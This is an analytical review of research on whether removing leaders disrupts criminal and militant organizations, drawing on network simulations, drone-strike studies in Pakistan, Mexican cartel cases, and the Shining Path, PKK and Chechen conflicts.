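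In a later paper on the same subject, *The Paradox of Intervention*, van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) note that the shorter routes behind this rise in efficiency are to be expected, because the replacement rules tend to link people who used to be further apart and keep the network connected. In the ring, for example, if the two neighbours of a lost member link up, the remaining members form a ring of nine, and the average distance falls from about 2.8 steps to 2.5. The network now looks more efficient, although it has lost a member and is no better at growing cannabis. The finding that the network stayed connected is better supported, but it also depends on how easily the simulated members could find substitutes.

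Duijn and his colleagues still saw value in police intervention, because replacing people creates new contacts that make the network more visible. They expected weaknesses to emerge over the long run if the police kept intervening and watched for the people who filled the gaps. They also found that disrupting a recently established network was more effective than disrupting an old one, which resembles Price's and Jordan's results on the age of terrorist groups.

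The time between attacks also matters. According to the study of the Brazilian police network, a network needs some time to settle after an attack, and police who strike again before then can treat it as if it could not recover. For example, if a broker takes three months to replace and the police arrest one every month, about three posts will be empty at any time. If they arrest one a year, a single post will be empty for a quarter of the year.

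Targeted arrests work better in other simulations. In *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), David Bright and colleagues compared five strategies with random removal, both with and without adaptation, and found that removing people with high betweenness broke up the network in the fewest steps. In their model, substitutes needed the right skill to complete a drug's supply chain, a more demanding rule than choosing them at random or by degree.

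Adaptation can also weaken a network. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) built a simulation from 16,847 drug deals between 7,295 users of a darknet market. Removing the most important users worked well only when the attack was large. If the attacker could reach just a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals worked better. After an attack, users became more cautious, made fewer contacts and dealt only with people they trusted, which left the market more vulnerable to the next attack.

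### Members who change their minds

In most of these models, the police remove people and the survivors fill the gaps. Van Elteren and his colleagues also let the survivors decide whether to remain criminals. They used Dutch police intelligence on 295 people with 603 links between them. The simulated people have different roles, and a criminal business needs one person in each role. A person gains from every complete business he could form with his contacts and their contacts, but each possible business also makes him more visible to the police, which reduces his gain.

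From time to time a person considers switching between crime and honest work, or adding or dropping a link. The probability that he makes the change is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*ε*))

where *Δ* is how much he would gain from it and *ε* is how error-prone his decisions are. If he would gain nothing, the probability is one half. A large gain makes the change likely unless *ε* is also large.

The researchers fitted the model to the police data and then simulated arrests, which cut all of a person's links. Arresting people with high betweenness was among the most effective ways to reduce crime. The numbers of active criminals and links both fell at first, but these effects did not last. Some other interventions increased criminal activity while leaving fewer links for the police to see, which the researchers call "criminal opacity amplification".

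The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), which announced the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that December, quotes van Elteren as saying that well-intended strategies can unintentionally make organized crime more resilient. The model shows how that could happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. The researchers measured an intervention's effect by the largest swing in crime in either direction at any later moment, so a brief spike counts as much as a lasting rise. The fitted model also had nearly twice the link density of the real data.

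Another limitation, more important for leadership, is that the model treats every relationship as equal and two-way, whereas a real boss can give orders to a subordinate who cannot give orders back. The researchers acknowledge this. Their simulated arrests therefore show what happens when a network loses a go-between, not when it loses someone whose authority others accept.

They also cite Operation Venetic, in which British, French and Dutch police arrested more than 800 people in 2020 after getting into an encrypted phone network. Within months, Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam. The seizures suggest that the trade continued, but they don't show whether the arrests reduced it, because seizures also rise when customs officers get better at finding drugs.

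### Incomplete maps

Police never see the whole of a secret network. They piece it together from arrests, surveillance and wiretaps, and *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026) describes the result as incomplete and uncertain at its edges. A member skilled enough to avoid telephones may be missing from it.

In *Garbage in Garbage out*, Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) tested the effect of incomplete data on four criminal and terrorist networks. They hid some members at random, chose targets from those still visible, and measured how quickly the whole network fell apart. Their measure of centralization is 1 for a perfect star and 0 for a ring.

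| Network | People | Links | Average degree | Centralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York cocaine ring | 28 | 40 | 2.9 | 0.84 |
| Madrid train bombers | 17 | 63 | 7.4 | 0.54 |
| 'Ndrangheta, an Italian mafia | 139 | 1,470 | 21.2 | 0.37 |
| London youth gang | 54 | 315 | 11.7 | 0.26 |

When the attacker had complete information, the two more centralized networks broke up more easily. Hiding members made the attacks less effective on all four networks, and hiding only 20% of members could severely weaken the best methods of choosing targets. To break up the London gang or the 'Ndrangheta network, an attacker would have needed an almost complete map of the network. Mistakes about who was linked to whom reduced the attacks' effectiveness much less, unless they affected a large share of the members.

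Centralization may not explain all of the difference between these networks. The 'Ndrangheta members had about seven times as many links each as the cocaine traffickers, and extra links provide more routes around a missing person. Yeung and his colleagues partly address this problem with artificial networks of roughly equal density, in which the less centralized ones were again more robust.

They also tested a way for a leader to hide, in which he drops the link to his best-connected contact and that contact gains new links to less connected members. Repeating this made the centralized networks much harder to break up but did almost nothing for the decentralized ones. Their featured example uses eight rounds with up to six changed links in each, or up to 48 changes in total. The cocaine ring had only 40 links to begin with, so changes on this scale are closer to rebuilding the organization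 than to hiding its leader.

### Connection is not the same as capability

The largest connected component shows who could pass a message to whom, but an organization needs more than communication. *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* (2026) notes that different measures of disruption reflect different aims, and that the choice of measure affects what police treat as success. A cannabis network that loses everyone who can tamper with the electricity supply may remain fully connected but be unable to run its plantations. A political movement may be able to reach all its members and still fail to agree on what to do.

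The cells of the Earth Liberation Front don't need links with one another, so an analyst who mapped them might wrongly conclude that the network had already collapsed. Whether removing individuals can stop such a group depends on how many cells it has and how quickly new ones form, neither of which appears on a map of its links.

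## Does removing leaders reduce violence or split the group?

An organization that loses its leader can survive but become much less dangerous, as the Shining Path did after Guzmán's capture. It can also split into several gangs that together kill more people than it did.

### Lost skill and lost control

In *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (2010), Wilner likens terrorism to a production line. One person scouts the target, another builds the bomb, and a third trains the bomber. Experienced people are slow to replace, and the survivors have to spend planning time on hiding. If lost skill is the main effect of a removal, the group should attempt fewer complicated attacks, fail at more of those it tries, and settle for easier targets.

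The other mechanism is loss of control over subordinates. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, divides control into communication, or telling members what to do, and punishing those who disobey. A new leader will probably be worse at both at first. He may also prefer to send fewer messages after seeing what happened to his predecessor.

Losing a leader's control over followers can lead to more violence if the leader was restraining them. Rigterink cites a study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States, which found leaders less prone to violence than followers. Al-Qaeda's leaders also repeatedly told their branches to kill fewer Muslim civilians. But if the leader pushes for violence, as Asahara did in Aum Shinrikyo, his followers may do less harm without him.

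Lost skill and lost control would both lead to more attacks on civilians, because civilians are easy to hit and fighters often worry less than their leaders about losing public support. A shift towards civilian targets therefore does not show which explanation is right. Failed bombs are better evidence of lost skill, while infighting and attacks the group declines to claim are better evidence of lost control.

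The leader's rank may matter too. *Targeting Quality or Quantity?* (2022) argues that senior leaders protect themselves by delegating operations to people below them. In such a group, losing a field commander could disrupt its attacks more immediately than losing its top leader.

### Four killings in Afghanistan

Wilner examined whether the Taliban's attacks became less skilled after four of its commanders were killed in 2007 and 2008. The most important was Mullah Dadullah, whom British special forces killed on May 12, 2007. For each death, Wilner compared attacks in the two or three weeks before it with attacks in an equal period after it.

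| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire and rocket attacks | 180 | 207 |
| Roadside and other improvised bombs | 109 | 116 |
| of which failed | 21 | 39 |
| Suicide bombings | 43 | 29 |
| of which failed | 18 | 14 |

Total attacks rose by 6%, from 332 to 352, but successful bombings of both kinds fell from 113 to 92. The Taliban relied more on gunfire and rockets, which Wilner considers its least effective method. A 2015 overview on Good Authority, a political science site, cites a similar finding by Daniel Byman that Hamas's attacks on Israelis became less lethal after successful strikes on its leaders.

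Wilner also reports a move towards softer targets, such as officials and aid workers, whose share of suicide bombings with a known target rose from 20% to 32%. The share rose only because attacks on soldiers, police and other guarded targets fell from 24 to 13. The Taliban carried out six suicide bombings against soft targets before the killings and six after, so these figures do not show that civilians were in more danger.

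Without a comparison group, it is hard to attribute any of these changes to the killings. Fighting in Afghanistan usually picked up in spring, so attacks would probably have increased after May 12 even if Dadullah had lived. Another of the four commanders, Mullah Mahmud Baluch, died on June 9. If Wilner used a three-week window for Dadullah and a two-week window for Baluch, the last days of May count both as "after" one killing and as "before" the other.

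A month after Dadullah's death, the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, barred members of the central command from working in southern Afghanistan and handed military strategy to district commanders. He gave up some control to protect his senior people. He also discouraged personality cults like Dadullah's, because the death of a hero demoralized the men. Omar chose Dadullah's brother Mansoor as the replacement, but later dismissed him for disobeying the Taliban's rules.

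### Hits and misses in Pakistan

Rigterink's study has a much stronger design. It covers American drone strikes between 2004 and 2015 in Pakistan's tribal areas, on the Afghan border. Like Johnston, she compared attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed.

She started with 443 accounts of strikes, 137 of which described a named target as a leader. Because officials and reporters tend to exaggerate the importance of men killed by drones, she kept only targets whom Stanford University's Mapping Militants project also listed as leaders. This left 15 hits and 30 misses. In some of the misses the leader had already left or had not yet arrived, and in others he was only wounded or turned up alive after the press had reported his death.

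The hits and misses looked alike on almost every measure except their dates. The average miss came in 2010 and the average hit in 2012. Attacks by the groups in her data increased more than eightfold over the whole period, so a simple comparison could have blamed the hits for a general rise. Rigterink dealt with this by estimating, for each group and month,

ln(attacks + 1) = group's usual level + month's general level + effect of being targeted + extra effect of a hit

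with a further adjustment for the number of drone strikes on the group. The last term measures what changes when a strike kills the leader instead of missing him. In the third month after a strike it was 0.533, and *e*^0.533 is about 1.7, which means roughly 70% more attacks.

The increases were 48% in the second month, 70% in the third and 53% in the sixth. A group carried out an average of seven attacks a month after a miss, so a hit added roughly three to five attacks in each of those months. In the other three months she could not distinguish the change from zero, and she found no effect beyond the seventh month. Misses had no detectable effect.

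Attacks were an estimated 17% higher on average over the fifteen months after a hit, so the groups were not just carrying out planned attacks early. If they had been, attacks should have fallen later in that period.

### Where the extra attacks happened

Most of the increase took place outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Rigterink counts attacks by al-Qaeda's branches as al-Qaeda's own. Over the period, its central organization carried out 30 attacks, compared with 907 by its branch in the Arabian Peninsula, 637 by al-Qaeda in Iraq and 248 by its North African branch.

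When she counted only al-Qaeda's central organization and its branch in the Indian subcontinent, the overall effect disappeared. She acknowledges that readers who reject her broader count may have to conclude that killing a leader did not change the number of attacks. She defends that count by arguing that al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan at least tried to control the branches, and that leaders of some branches spent time there. Her argument is reasonable, but the earlier evidence that bin Laden had limited control over the branches makes it less certain that a death in Pakistan caused an attack in Yemen.

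Judging by the percentages in Rigterink's comparison of hits and misses, only six of the fifteen hits killed al-Qaeda leaders. A result that depends on six deaths could easily reflect other events in Yemen or Iraq, although she also ran versions of the analysis that allow for different trends in each world region.

Her finding about hierarchy has the same limitation. Attacks increased more in groups with strong central control, as one would expect if a leader's death does more damage where he had more control. In the other groups attacks did not rise, and in the fourth month they were about 40% lower. But she classifies only al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban as centrally controlled, and just one of the hits killed a Taliban leader.

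Other results suggest a loss of control. Unclaimed attacks increased, and so did the number of small affiliated groups carrying out their first attack, which Rigterink uses as a measure of splintering. Infighting also increased, but she recorded only forty cases. Claimed attacks and attacks on military targets rose too, which fits revenge or a show of strength better. She found no sign that groups were replacing ambitious attacks with small ones, and no increase in attacks after strikes that killed civilians.

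### Do attacks shift towards civilians?

Abrahms and Mierau (2017), in *Leadership Matters*, studied attempts to kill militant leaders in the Afghanistan-Pakistan region and in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In both regions, militants shifted their violence from military to civilian targets after a successful strike. Their preferred explanation is that the loss of leaders gives more power to lower-level members, who have fewer scruples about killing civilians.

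*Explaining Terrorism* (2015), an earlier article by Abrahms and Potter, illustrates this with the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group active in the uprising that began in 2000. They argue that junior members already had reasons to want attacks on civilians, and that pressure on the group's leaders freed these members to carry them out.

Rigterink objects that Abrahms and Mierau had to treat all the militant groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan as one, because their data lumped different Taliban organizations together. As a result, they could not account for differences between groups or changes over time. Drones became more likely to hit their targets over the years, so any unrelated trend towards attacking civilians would look like an effect of the hits.

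She nonetheless overstates the agreement when she describes her results as echoing theirs, on the grounds that attacks on civilian targets increased after a hit. Her civilian category includes practically every attack, since the groups averaged 5.06 attacks a month on civilian targets and 5.07 attacks in total. Attacks on military targets also rose by 70% to 80% in the same three months. The groups in her data attacked both kinds of target more often, whereas Abrahms and Mierau found that militants switched from one kind to another.

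### Ten killings and the worldwide total

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the "War on Terror"*, Carson (2017) asked whether the deaths of ten al-Qaeda leaders changed the level of jihadist violence worldwide. The leaders died between 2002 and 2012 and included bin Laden, al-Zarqawi and the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. She tracked 9,436 attacks by 74 groups from 1994 to 2013.

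None of the ten deaths had a detectable effect on the total number of attacks. Fatal attacks seemed to increase after four of the deaths, but three of those four men died between May and September 2011. None of the increases remained statistically significant when Carson adjusted for a general change after the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks.

The results for suicide attacks are harder to interpret. Carson's second method, based on the number of days between attacks, linked bin Laden's death to fewer suicide bombings. The same model gives estimates of almost equal size and opposite sign for the death of Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, another senior leader, less than four months later. That pattern often means a model can't separate the effects of two events so close in time. Carson's article is also inconsistent about the effect of al-Rahman's death on suicide attacks, which it describes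 as a decrease in one passage and an increase in another.

Carson concludes that the killings had mostly negligible effects. Her study is good evidence that they did not cause a large drop in jihadist violence worldwide, but much weaker evidence of how they affected the organizations whose leaders were killed. Most of the 74 groups, including Boko Haram in Nigeria, did not take orders from any of those leaders.

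### Fewer attacks or more?

Johnston found fewer insurgent attacks after successful removals, at least when he adjusted for region and method. Rigterink found more, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Leaders | Attacks counted | Period after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston | Top leaders of insurgencies, mostly 1975–2003 | In the war being fought | Same year |
| Rigterink | Leaders of various ranks, 2004–2015 | Worldwide | Each of the next six months |
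| Carson | Ten al-Qaeda leaders, 2002–2012 | Worldwide, by 74 groups | Until the end of 2013 |
| Wilner | Four Taliban commanders, 2007–2008 | In Afghanistan | Two or three weeks |

Much of the disagreement is probably due to where the studies measured violence. Johnston counted violence in the country where the government was fighting the group, and Rigterink found no general increase in Pakistan or Afghanistan. According to two other studies she cites, the drone campaign reduced violence in the tribal areas. A strike could weaken nearby militants and still reduce the leadership's control over a branch thousands of kilometres away.

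Rigterink and Johnston also studied leaders of different ranks. By Rigterink's figures, only two of the fifteen leaders killed had ever been first in command of a group, so her results mainly describe the loss of senior subordinates and do not contradict Johnston's findings about top leaders.

Comparing strikes that hit with strikes that missed also leaves out the effect of fear, because leaders who survive a near miss are frightened too. Al-Qaeda's letters suggest that this effect was large. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022), a review of captured correspondence, concludes that the strikes lowered the quality of al-Qaeda's personnel, forced it to communicate less and drove it out of its Pakistani refuge. This conclusion and the hit-or-miss result could both be true if the campaign wore the organization down while each successful strike briefly reduced its leaders' control.

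When a group's leaders lose control, members who ignore orders may kill people the leaders would have spared, but they are also easier for a government to find. *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups* (2024), which draws on letters from bin Laden's house, argues that leaders can work out how to evade surveillance but that lower-level members resist the necessary precautions. Leaders of decentralized groups find it hard to enforce these precautions.

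A government's actions after a strike may matter as much as the strike. *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that drones weakened al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban but that a local partner still has to restore order. The governments in Johnston's study were already fighting the insurgents whose leaders they removed, whereas al-Qaeda's distant branches did not necessarily face an army ready to exploit the confusion.

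### Traffickers in Mexico

In December 2006 the Mexican government began a military campaign against drug traffickers and set out to capture or kill their leaders. Gabriela Calderón, Gustavo Robles, Alberto Díaz-Cayeros and Beatriz Magaloni examined the results in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015).

They compared municipalities where the authorities had removed a trafficker with those where the authorities had not. Suppose that killings rise from ten to sixteen a month in municipalities with a removal and from ten to twelve in the others. The estimated effect is four killings a month, because two of the extra six would probably have happened anyway. For some comparisons, they combined several municipalities without a removal into an artificial one whose earlier violence closely matched that of the municipality where the removal occurred.

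After the authorities captured or killed a leader, homicides linked to trafficking increased, mostly in the first six months. Homicides in the general population increased too, and that rise lasted longer. Removing a lieutenant increased violence only in municipalities on the transport network, where control of a route is worth fighting for.

The difference in timing suggests that rivals and would-be successors fight over the business soon after a leader falls. Local gunmen who no longer answer to anyone may then turn to robbery, kidnapping and extortion, which harm people outside the drug trade. The comparison cannot fully rule out that the authorities caught leaders where a conflict was about to break out anyway, perhaps because a rival had informed on them.

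According to Good Authority's overview, Brian Phillips found that removing Mexican traffickers was associated with less violence in the short term and more in the long term. The reductions occurred only when the authorities arrested, rather than killed, middle-ranking traffickers. The two studies have different results for the first months, but in both, targeting top leaders carries the greater risk. Phillips's result for arrests contrasts with Johnston's finding that killing insurgent leaders did far more to end a campaign than capturing them.

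The Beltrán Leyva organization shows how one cartel can become several. Mexican marines killed its leader, Arturo Beltrán Leyva, in December 2009, and his brother Héctor then fought the cartel's chief enforcer, Edgar Valdez, for control. The cartel broke up into smaller gangs, one of which, Guerreros Unidos, took part in the disappearance of 43 students in the state of Guerrero in 2014. The operation against Beltrán Leyva looks much more successful if judged by the end of the original cartel than by its effects on the people of Guerrero.

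The Sinaloa Cartel split after American authorities arrested one of its founders, Ismael Zambada, in July 2024. A son of his former partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán had brought him to the United States. By September Zambada's followers were at war with a faction led by Guzmán's sons, and the fighting continued through 2025. The arrest alone may not have caused the war, because the betrayal that led to it was also a reason to fight. The case also shows a difficulty for studies that compare municipalities, because the arrest happened in the United States and the killings in Mexico.

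In February 2026 Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Within hours cartel members were burning vehicles and blocking roads in several states. Retaliation on that scale takes coordination, so the first response looked more like revenge by a working organization than a sign of a split. A succession struggle would take longer to appear in the homicide figures.

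### Why businesses may split more easily than causes

Small groups of traffickers can profit on their own, as they did in Colombia, while an insurgent cell gains little by acting alone. A regional boss may therefore pay part of his income to a cartel's leader mainly for protection and help settling disputes, since traffickers cannot take one another to court. Once no leader can provide these services, the boss has less reason to keep paying. His gunmen work for wages and can leave the cartel with him.

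A faction that leaves a political movement may lose the movement's name, its outside supporters and its influence in any negotiation. Members who believe in the cause also have a reason to accept a successor they dislike.

But political groups also split. The Pakistani Taliban broke apart in 2009 after fighting among three of its leaders. Hakimullah Mehsud, who later led the group, was reportedly ready for peace talks when a drone strike killed him, and the group then divided over whether to hold them. The split between al-Qaeda and the Islamic State was also about strategy and authority more than money. A shared cause may hold a group together after its leader dies, but only while members agree on what the cause requires.

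## Can a captured or living leader order an organization to stop?

A leader whom members obey can order them to stop fighting as well as to fight. Killing him removes that option, a loss that most research on decapitation ignores. Erdoğdu (2025), in *Leadership decapitation in civil war*, argues that scholars have focused on an organization's ability to produce violence and neglected its negotiations with the state. Erdoğdu also treats arrest and killing separately, which makes sense because a jailed leader can still send letters, receive visitors and endorse a deal. According to a summary from BISA, the British International Studies Association, an arrest may split the organization or make its leader "a kingmaker in peace talks". It may also strengthen radicals who are still at large.

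### What an order to stop requires

An order to stop works only if it reaches the members and they believe it is genuine. A captured leader can speak only when his jailers let him, so his followers may suspect that the order was forged or made under threat. A government that wants to use his authority therefore has to let him meet people his followers trust, which also gives him a chance to direct the fighting.

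Members then have to obey a man who can no longer reward or punish them. A leader who inspired them but left operations to others may be well placed to order them to stop, because his authority never depended on running daily operations. Freeman's example of a leader who changed his movement's methods is Gerry Adams, who led the Provisional IRA to accept politics alongside violence and eventually in place of it. Although Adams was free and widely admired, he could not persuade everyone. Dissidents formed the Real IRA in 1997 and killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh the following year.

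The government also has to believe that the order will last, and members have to believe that the government will keep its promises. Members often have more reason to worry, because once they have handed in their weapons, they cannot punish the government for breaking its promises, so it has less reason to keep them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can block a deal that both sides would prefer to more fighting, even if the leader is sincere and all his followers obey.

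### Guzmán's two instructions

Peruvian police captured Guzmán, the leader of the Shining Path, in a house in Lima on September 12, 1992. Twelve days later the government displayed him to the press in a cage, where he told his followers that his capture was only a bend in the road and the war should go on. A year later he reversed himself. On October 1, 1993, President Alberto Fujimori told the UN General Assembly that Guzmán had written to ask for talks on a peace agreement, and Peruvian television showed Guzmán reading his appeal aloud.

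Deaths from political violence in Peru fell from thousands a year at the start of the 1990s to hundreds by the middle of the decade. Deaths were already falling in 1993, while Guzmán's public instruction was still to fight, so the peace call cannot explain the early decline. That timing supports Johnston, who credits the capture itself with crippling the group. But other measures were also working against the group. The police had seized records that led them to other members, the army was arming peasant patrols, and a 1992 law offered lighter sentences to members who surrendered and informed.

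The peace call divided the remaining members. Many of the group's prisoners accepted it, but Ramírez, who had taken command outside prison, refused, and some supporters dismissed the letters as a government hoax. His faction fought on until the army captured him in July 1999, almost six years after the call. The remnants then split. In the Upper Huallaga valley, a commander known as Artemio stayed loyal to Guzmán and asked for a political settlement, while a band further south denounced Guzmán and kept fighting. The authorities captured Artemio in February 2012.

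Guzmán's appeal is a poor test of whether a prisoner can deliver a negotiated peace, because Fujimori offered the Shining Path no settlement. Fujimori was winning the war, and news of a beaten enemy could only help him in the referendum on a new constitution a few weeks later. Members who might have stopped fighting in return for concessions had no offer to accept, and Ramírez could present surrender as the only alternative to war.

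### Öcalan and the PKK

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) took up arms against Turkey in 1984. The conflict has killed more than 40,000 people, according to ČT24's *Turecký parlament schválil zákon, který by umožnil propuštění části členů PKK*, a Czech television report based on Reuters. Turkish agents captured the group's founder, Abdullah Öcalan, in Kenya in February 1999.

Freeman notes that supporters of leadership targeting cite the PKK as a success. For several years it looked like one, partly because Öcalan, under sentence of death, told his fighters in August 1999 to stop the war and withdraw from Turkey. Most of them complied, and the ceasefire lasted until 2004. He called another in 2013, which collapsed in 2015. *PKK takes small step but terror-free Türkiye still in progress*, an article in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, blames the collapse on the PKK, which it says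 stockpiled weapons during the talks. Kurdish politicians blame President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who disowned an outline for peace that his ministers had presented jointly with them. Both times Öcalan was able to pause the war, but the PKK kept its weapons and command and could start fighting again.

The latest attempt began in October 2024, when Devlet Bahçeli, a nationalist ally of Erdoğan who had long been hostile to the Kurdish movement, proposed that Öcalan address parliament and announce the end of the PKK. The table shows what followed. The 2025 dates come from KurdPress' *قاراسو* (2026), and the dates of the 2026 withdrawals come from Daily Sabah's *PKK abandons more shelters in Iraq as terror-free Türkiye gains pace* (2026).

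| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27, 2025 | Öcalan calls on the PKK to disarm and dissolve |
| May 2025 | The PKK announces that it will do so |
| July 11, 2025 | Thirty members burn their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq |
| October 26, 2025 | The PKK announces that its forces are leaving Turkey |
| August 18, 2026 | A Turkish law on the treatment of former members takes effect |
| October 8, 2026 | The PKK leaves four sites in the Metina area of northern Iraq |
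| November 18, 2026 | It leaves fourteen more in the Hakurk area |

The PKK announced its dissolution within three months of its imprisoned founder asking for it, although it had survived for 26 years with him in prison. A researcher who asked only whether the group collapsed without him would have counted his capture as a failure. A leader whose death would not end an organization may still be able to end it by an order. After a leader dies, his followers can say they are continuing his work, and a successor can claim to act in his name, but if he is alive and tells them to stop, anyone who fights on has to defy him.

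The PKK case alone cannot prove that a captured leader can order an organization to stop, and the PKK had other reasons to do so. Turkish drones and raids had pushed most of its fighters into the mountains of Iraq, and the fall of the Syrian government in December 2024 had changed the prospects of its Syrian branch. Its commanders may have wanted to stop and used Öcalan's call as an honourable way out. Even then, the call helped by letting them all stop at once, so none had to give up first. The PKK had also obeyed his ceasefire calls in 1999 and 2013, under quite different military conditions, which suggests that his authority was real.

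But his authority had limits. The commander of the Syrian force led by the YPG, the PKK's offshoot, said that the 2025 call did not apply to his fighters. According to Daily Sabah, the YPG later gave in to demands to join Syria's new security forces, but those demands came from the government in Damascus.

### The dispute over who moves first

By early December 2026, Turkey had not confirmed that the PKK had disarmed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) explains that, under the August law, the security agencies must first find that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and has surrendered all its weapons and ammunition. The National Security Council must then confirm and publish that finding. Only then can the authorities defer cases against former members, for five years if the offence carries a maximum of 15 years in prison and for ten years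 if it carries more.

Parliament passed the law by 467 votes to 87, according to Bianet's *Parliament passes bill suspending sentences for PKK members*. The law excludes intentional killings, along with the gravest offences committed before June 2005, so it does not cover Öcalan. The PKK's leaders objected that fighters could not come home if they risked prison for political activity. They also wanted Öcalan to be free to coordinate the process, and warned that much of the law would otherwise have no effect.

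The National Security Council noted progress at its November 26 meeting but did not confirm disarmament, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Merakla bekleniyordu* (2026). KurdPress reports that Mustafa Karasu, a senior PKK figure, told an interviewer that the steps already taken should have been enough and that the law leaves out the group's well-known commanders. Those commanders would presumably have to order the last units to disarm, and the law gives them little personal reason to do so. Daily Sabah's *Erdoğan hosts key party in terror-free Türkiye process* reports that Erdoğan replied to such complaints on December 2, calling verified disarmament the essence of the law and insisting that it must come first.

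Both positions are reasonable, which makes the commitment problem hard to solve. The PKK has used ceasefires to recover before, and there is little visible evidence that it is disarming. In *Silah bırakma sürecinde kritik eşik*, a column written before the council met, Aydemir observes that nobody has published an inventory of surrendered weapons that outsiders could check, and that an empty camp does not show what happened to its guns. But a fighter who hands over a rifle cannot get it back if a future government changes the law. Al-Monitor's *How Turkey's PKK amnesty law entwines Kurds' hopes with Erdogan's ambitions* (2026) notes that the law could win Erdoğan the votes he needs for a third term. That gives him a reason to continue the process for now, but it may make Kurds wonder how long his interest will last.

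The delay also affects what Öcalan can do. His supporters expected him to issue another call on November 27, the anniversary of the PKK's founding, but soL Haber's *Öcalan'ın yeni bir çağrı yapacağı iddia edilmişti* (2026) reports that it was postponed because verification was late. If he tells fighters to come home before the law protects them, he risks losing authority by giving an instruction they have good reason to refuse. A parliamentary commission to monitor the process was due to meet for the first time on December 4, according to NTV's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan, DEM Parti heyetiyle görüştü* (2026).

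### Chechnya after Dudayev

Russia killed Dzhokhar Dudayev, the leader of Chechnya's war for independence, instead of capturing him. On April 21, 1996, two missiles struck him while he was talking on a satellite phone. Robert Pape, in *Killing an enemy leader often escalates conflict and chaos* (2026), says that the caller was King Hassan II of Morocco, who had agreed to mediate. Other accounts say Dudayev was talking to a Russian member of parliament. If Pape is right, Russia used a channel for peace talks to locate Dudayev, which would give later leaders a good reason to refuse such calls.

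Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, treats Chechnya as the model of a perfectly executed strike that fails. He argues that Dudayev's killing united the resistance and shifted power to commanders who were more willing to escalate, such as Shamil Basayev. More generally, he argues that a martyr's successors have to show defiance, which makes diplomacy harder and war more likely. He concludes that Dudayev's death fuelled years of bloody war.

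The events of the next few months don't fit this well. Five weeks after the killing, Dudayev's successor, Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, went to Moscow and agreed to a ceasefire that soon broke down. In August Chechen fighters retook the capital, Grozny. On August 31 their chief of staff, Aslan Maskhadov, signed an accord with the Russian security chief, Alexander Lebed, in Khasavyurt. Under the accord, which Pape's article omits, Russia agreed to withdraw its troops, and the two sides put off the question of independence until the end of 2001. The following January, Chechens elected Maskhadov president over Basayev by more than two to one.

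He is right that the resistance did not fall apart, as the recapture of Grozny showed. But within about four months of losing its leader, it had negotiated an end to the war through a relative moderate. Russia signed mainly because it had lost the city and the war was unpopular at home, not because the leader had been killed. A study that measured only whether the fighting ended in the year a leader died would count this case as a success, even though the government had lost.

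War returned three years later. Maskhadov never gained control of the field commanders, and kidnapping for ransom became a business. In August 1999 Basayev and an Arab commander known as Khattab led fighters into the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan. Bombs then destroyed apartment buildings in Russian cities. The government blamed Chechens, and Russian troops invaded again.

Dudayev might have restrained Basayev, as Pape could reply. But in June 1995, while Dudayev was alive and in charge, Basayev led a mass hostage-taking at a hospital in Budyonnovsk in which more than 100 people died. Dudayev had also faced armed opponents of his own before the first war. The case is better evidence that a successor may be unable to enforce a peace he signs than that killing a leader makes it impossible to sign one.

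In early 2005, Maskhadov provided a clearer test of Russia's willingness to negotiate when he ordered a unilateral ceasefire and appealed for talks. The Russian government, which regarded him as a terrorist, did not accept the offer, and its forces killed him that March.

### Willing to talk, able to deliver

Removing a leader can make an organization more willing to negotiate but less able to, or the reverse. A hardliner's death, for example, may bring in a successor who wants peace but whom half the commanders ignore. Brian O'Neill, a former senior American intelligence officer, makes a similar point about states, including Iran in 2026, arguing that weakening an enemy on the battlefield does not show whether it will bargain.

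Civil wars in which governments remove the rebel leader often seem to end without a bargain. In *Lasting peace or temporary calm?*, Kirssa Cline Ryckman (2020) found that these wars tended to end through inactivity, with the fighting fading away, rather than through outright government victory. She had expected the loss of a leader to tip the balance towards the government. Her data cover civil wars from 1989 to 2014, according to Peace Science Digest. Johnston, who found more government victories, studied different years and made a different comparison.

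Ryckman also found that removing a leader had no effect on whether the war started again. That may satisfy a government that mainly wants the killing to stop, since violence falls without a greater risk of relapse. But the result does not support the hope that decapitation settles a conflict permanently.

A change of leader alone does not necessarily lead to negotiations either, according to Kathleen Cunningham and Katherine Sawyer's *Conflict negotiations and rebel leader selection* (2019), which records how rebel leaders came to power in civil wars from 1989 to 2011. Talks were more likely when a local process, particularly an election, had chosen the leader. Cunningham and Sawyer argue that such a leader makes the group look more cohesive, so the state is less uncertain about whether a settlement would succeed. But an election does not guarantee that the group is cohesive. Maskhadov won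 an election that outside observers broadly accepted, yet he could not stop Basayev from marching into Dagestan.

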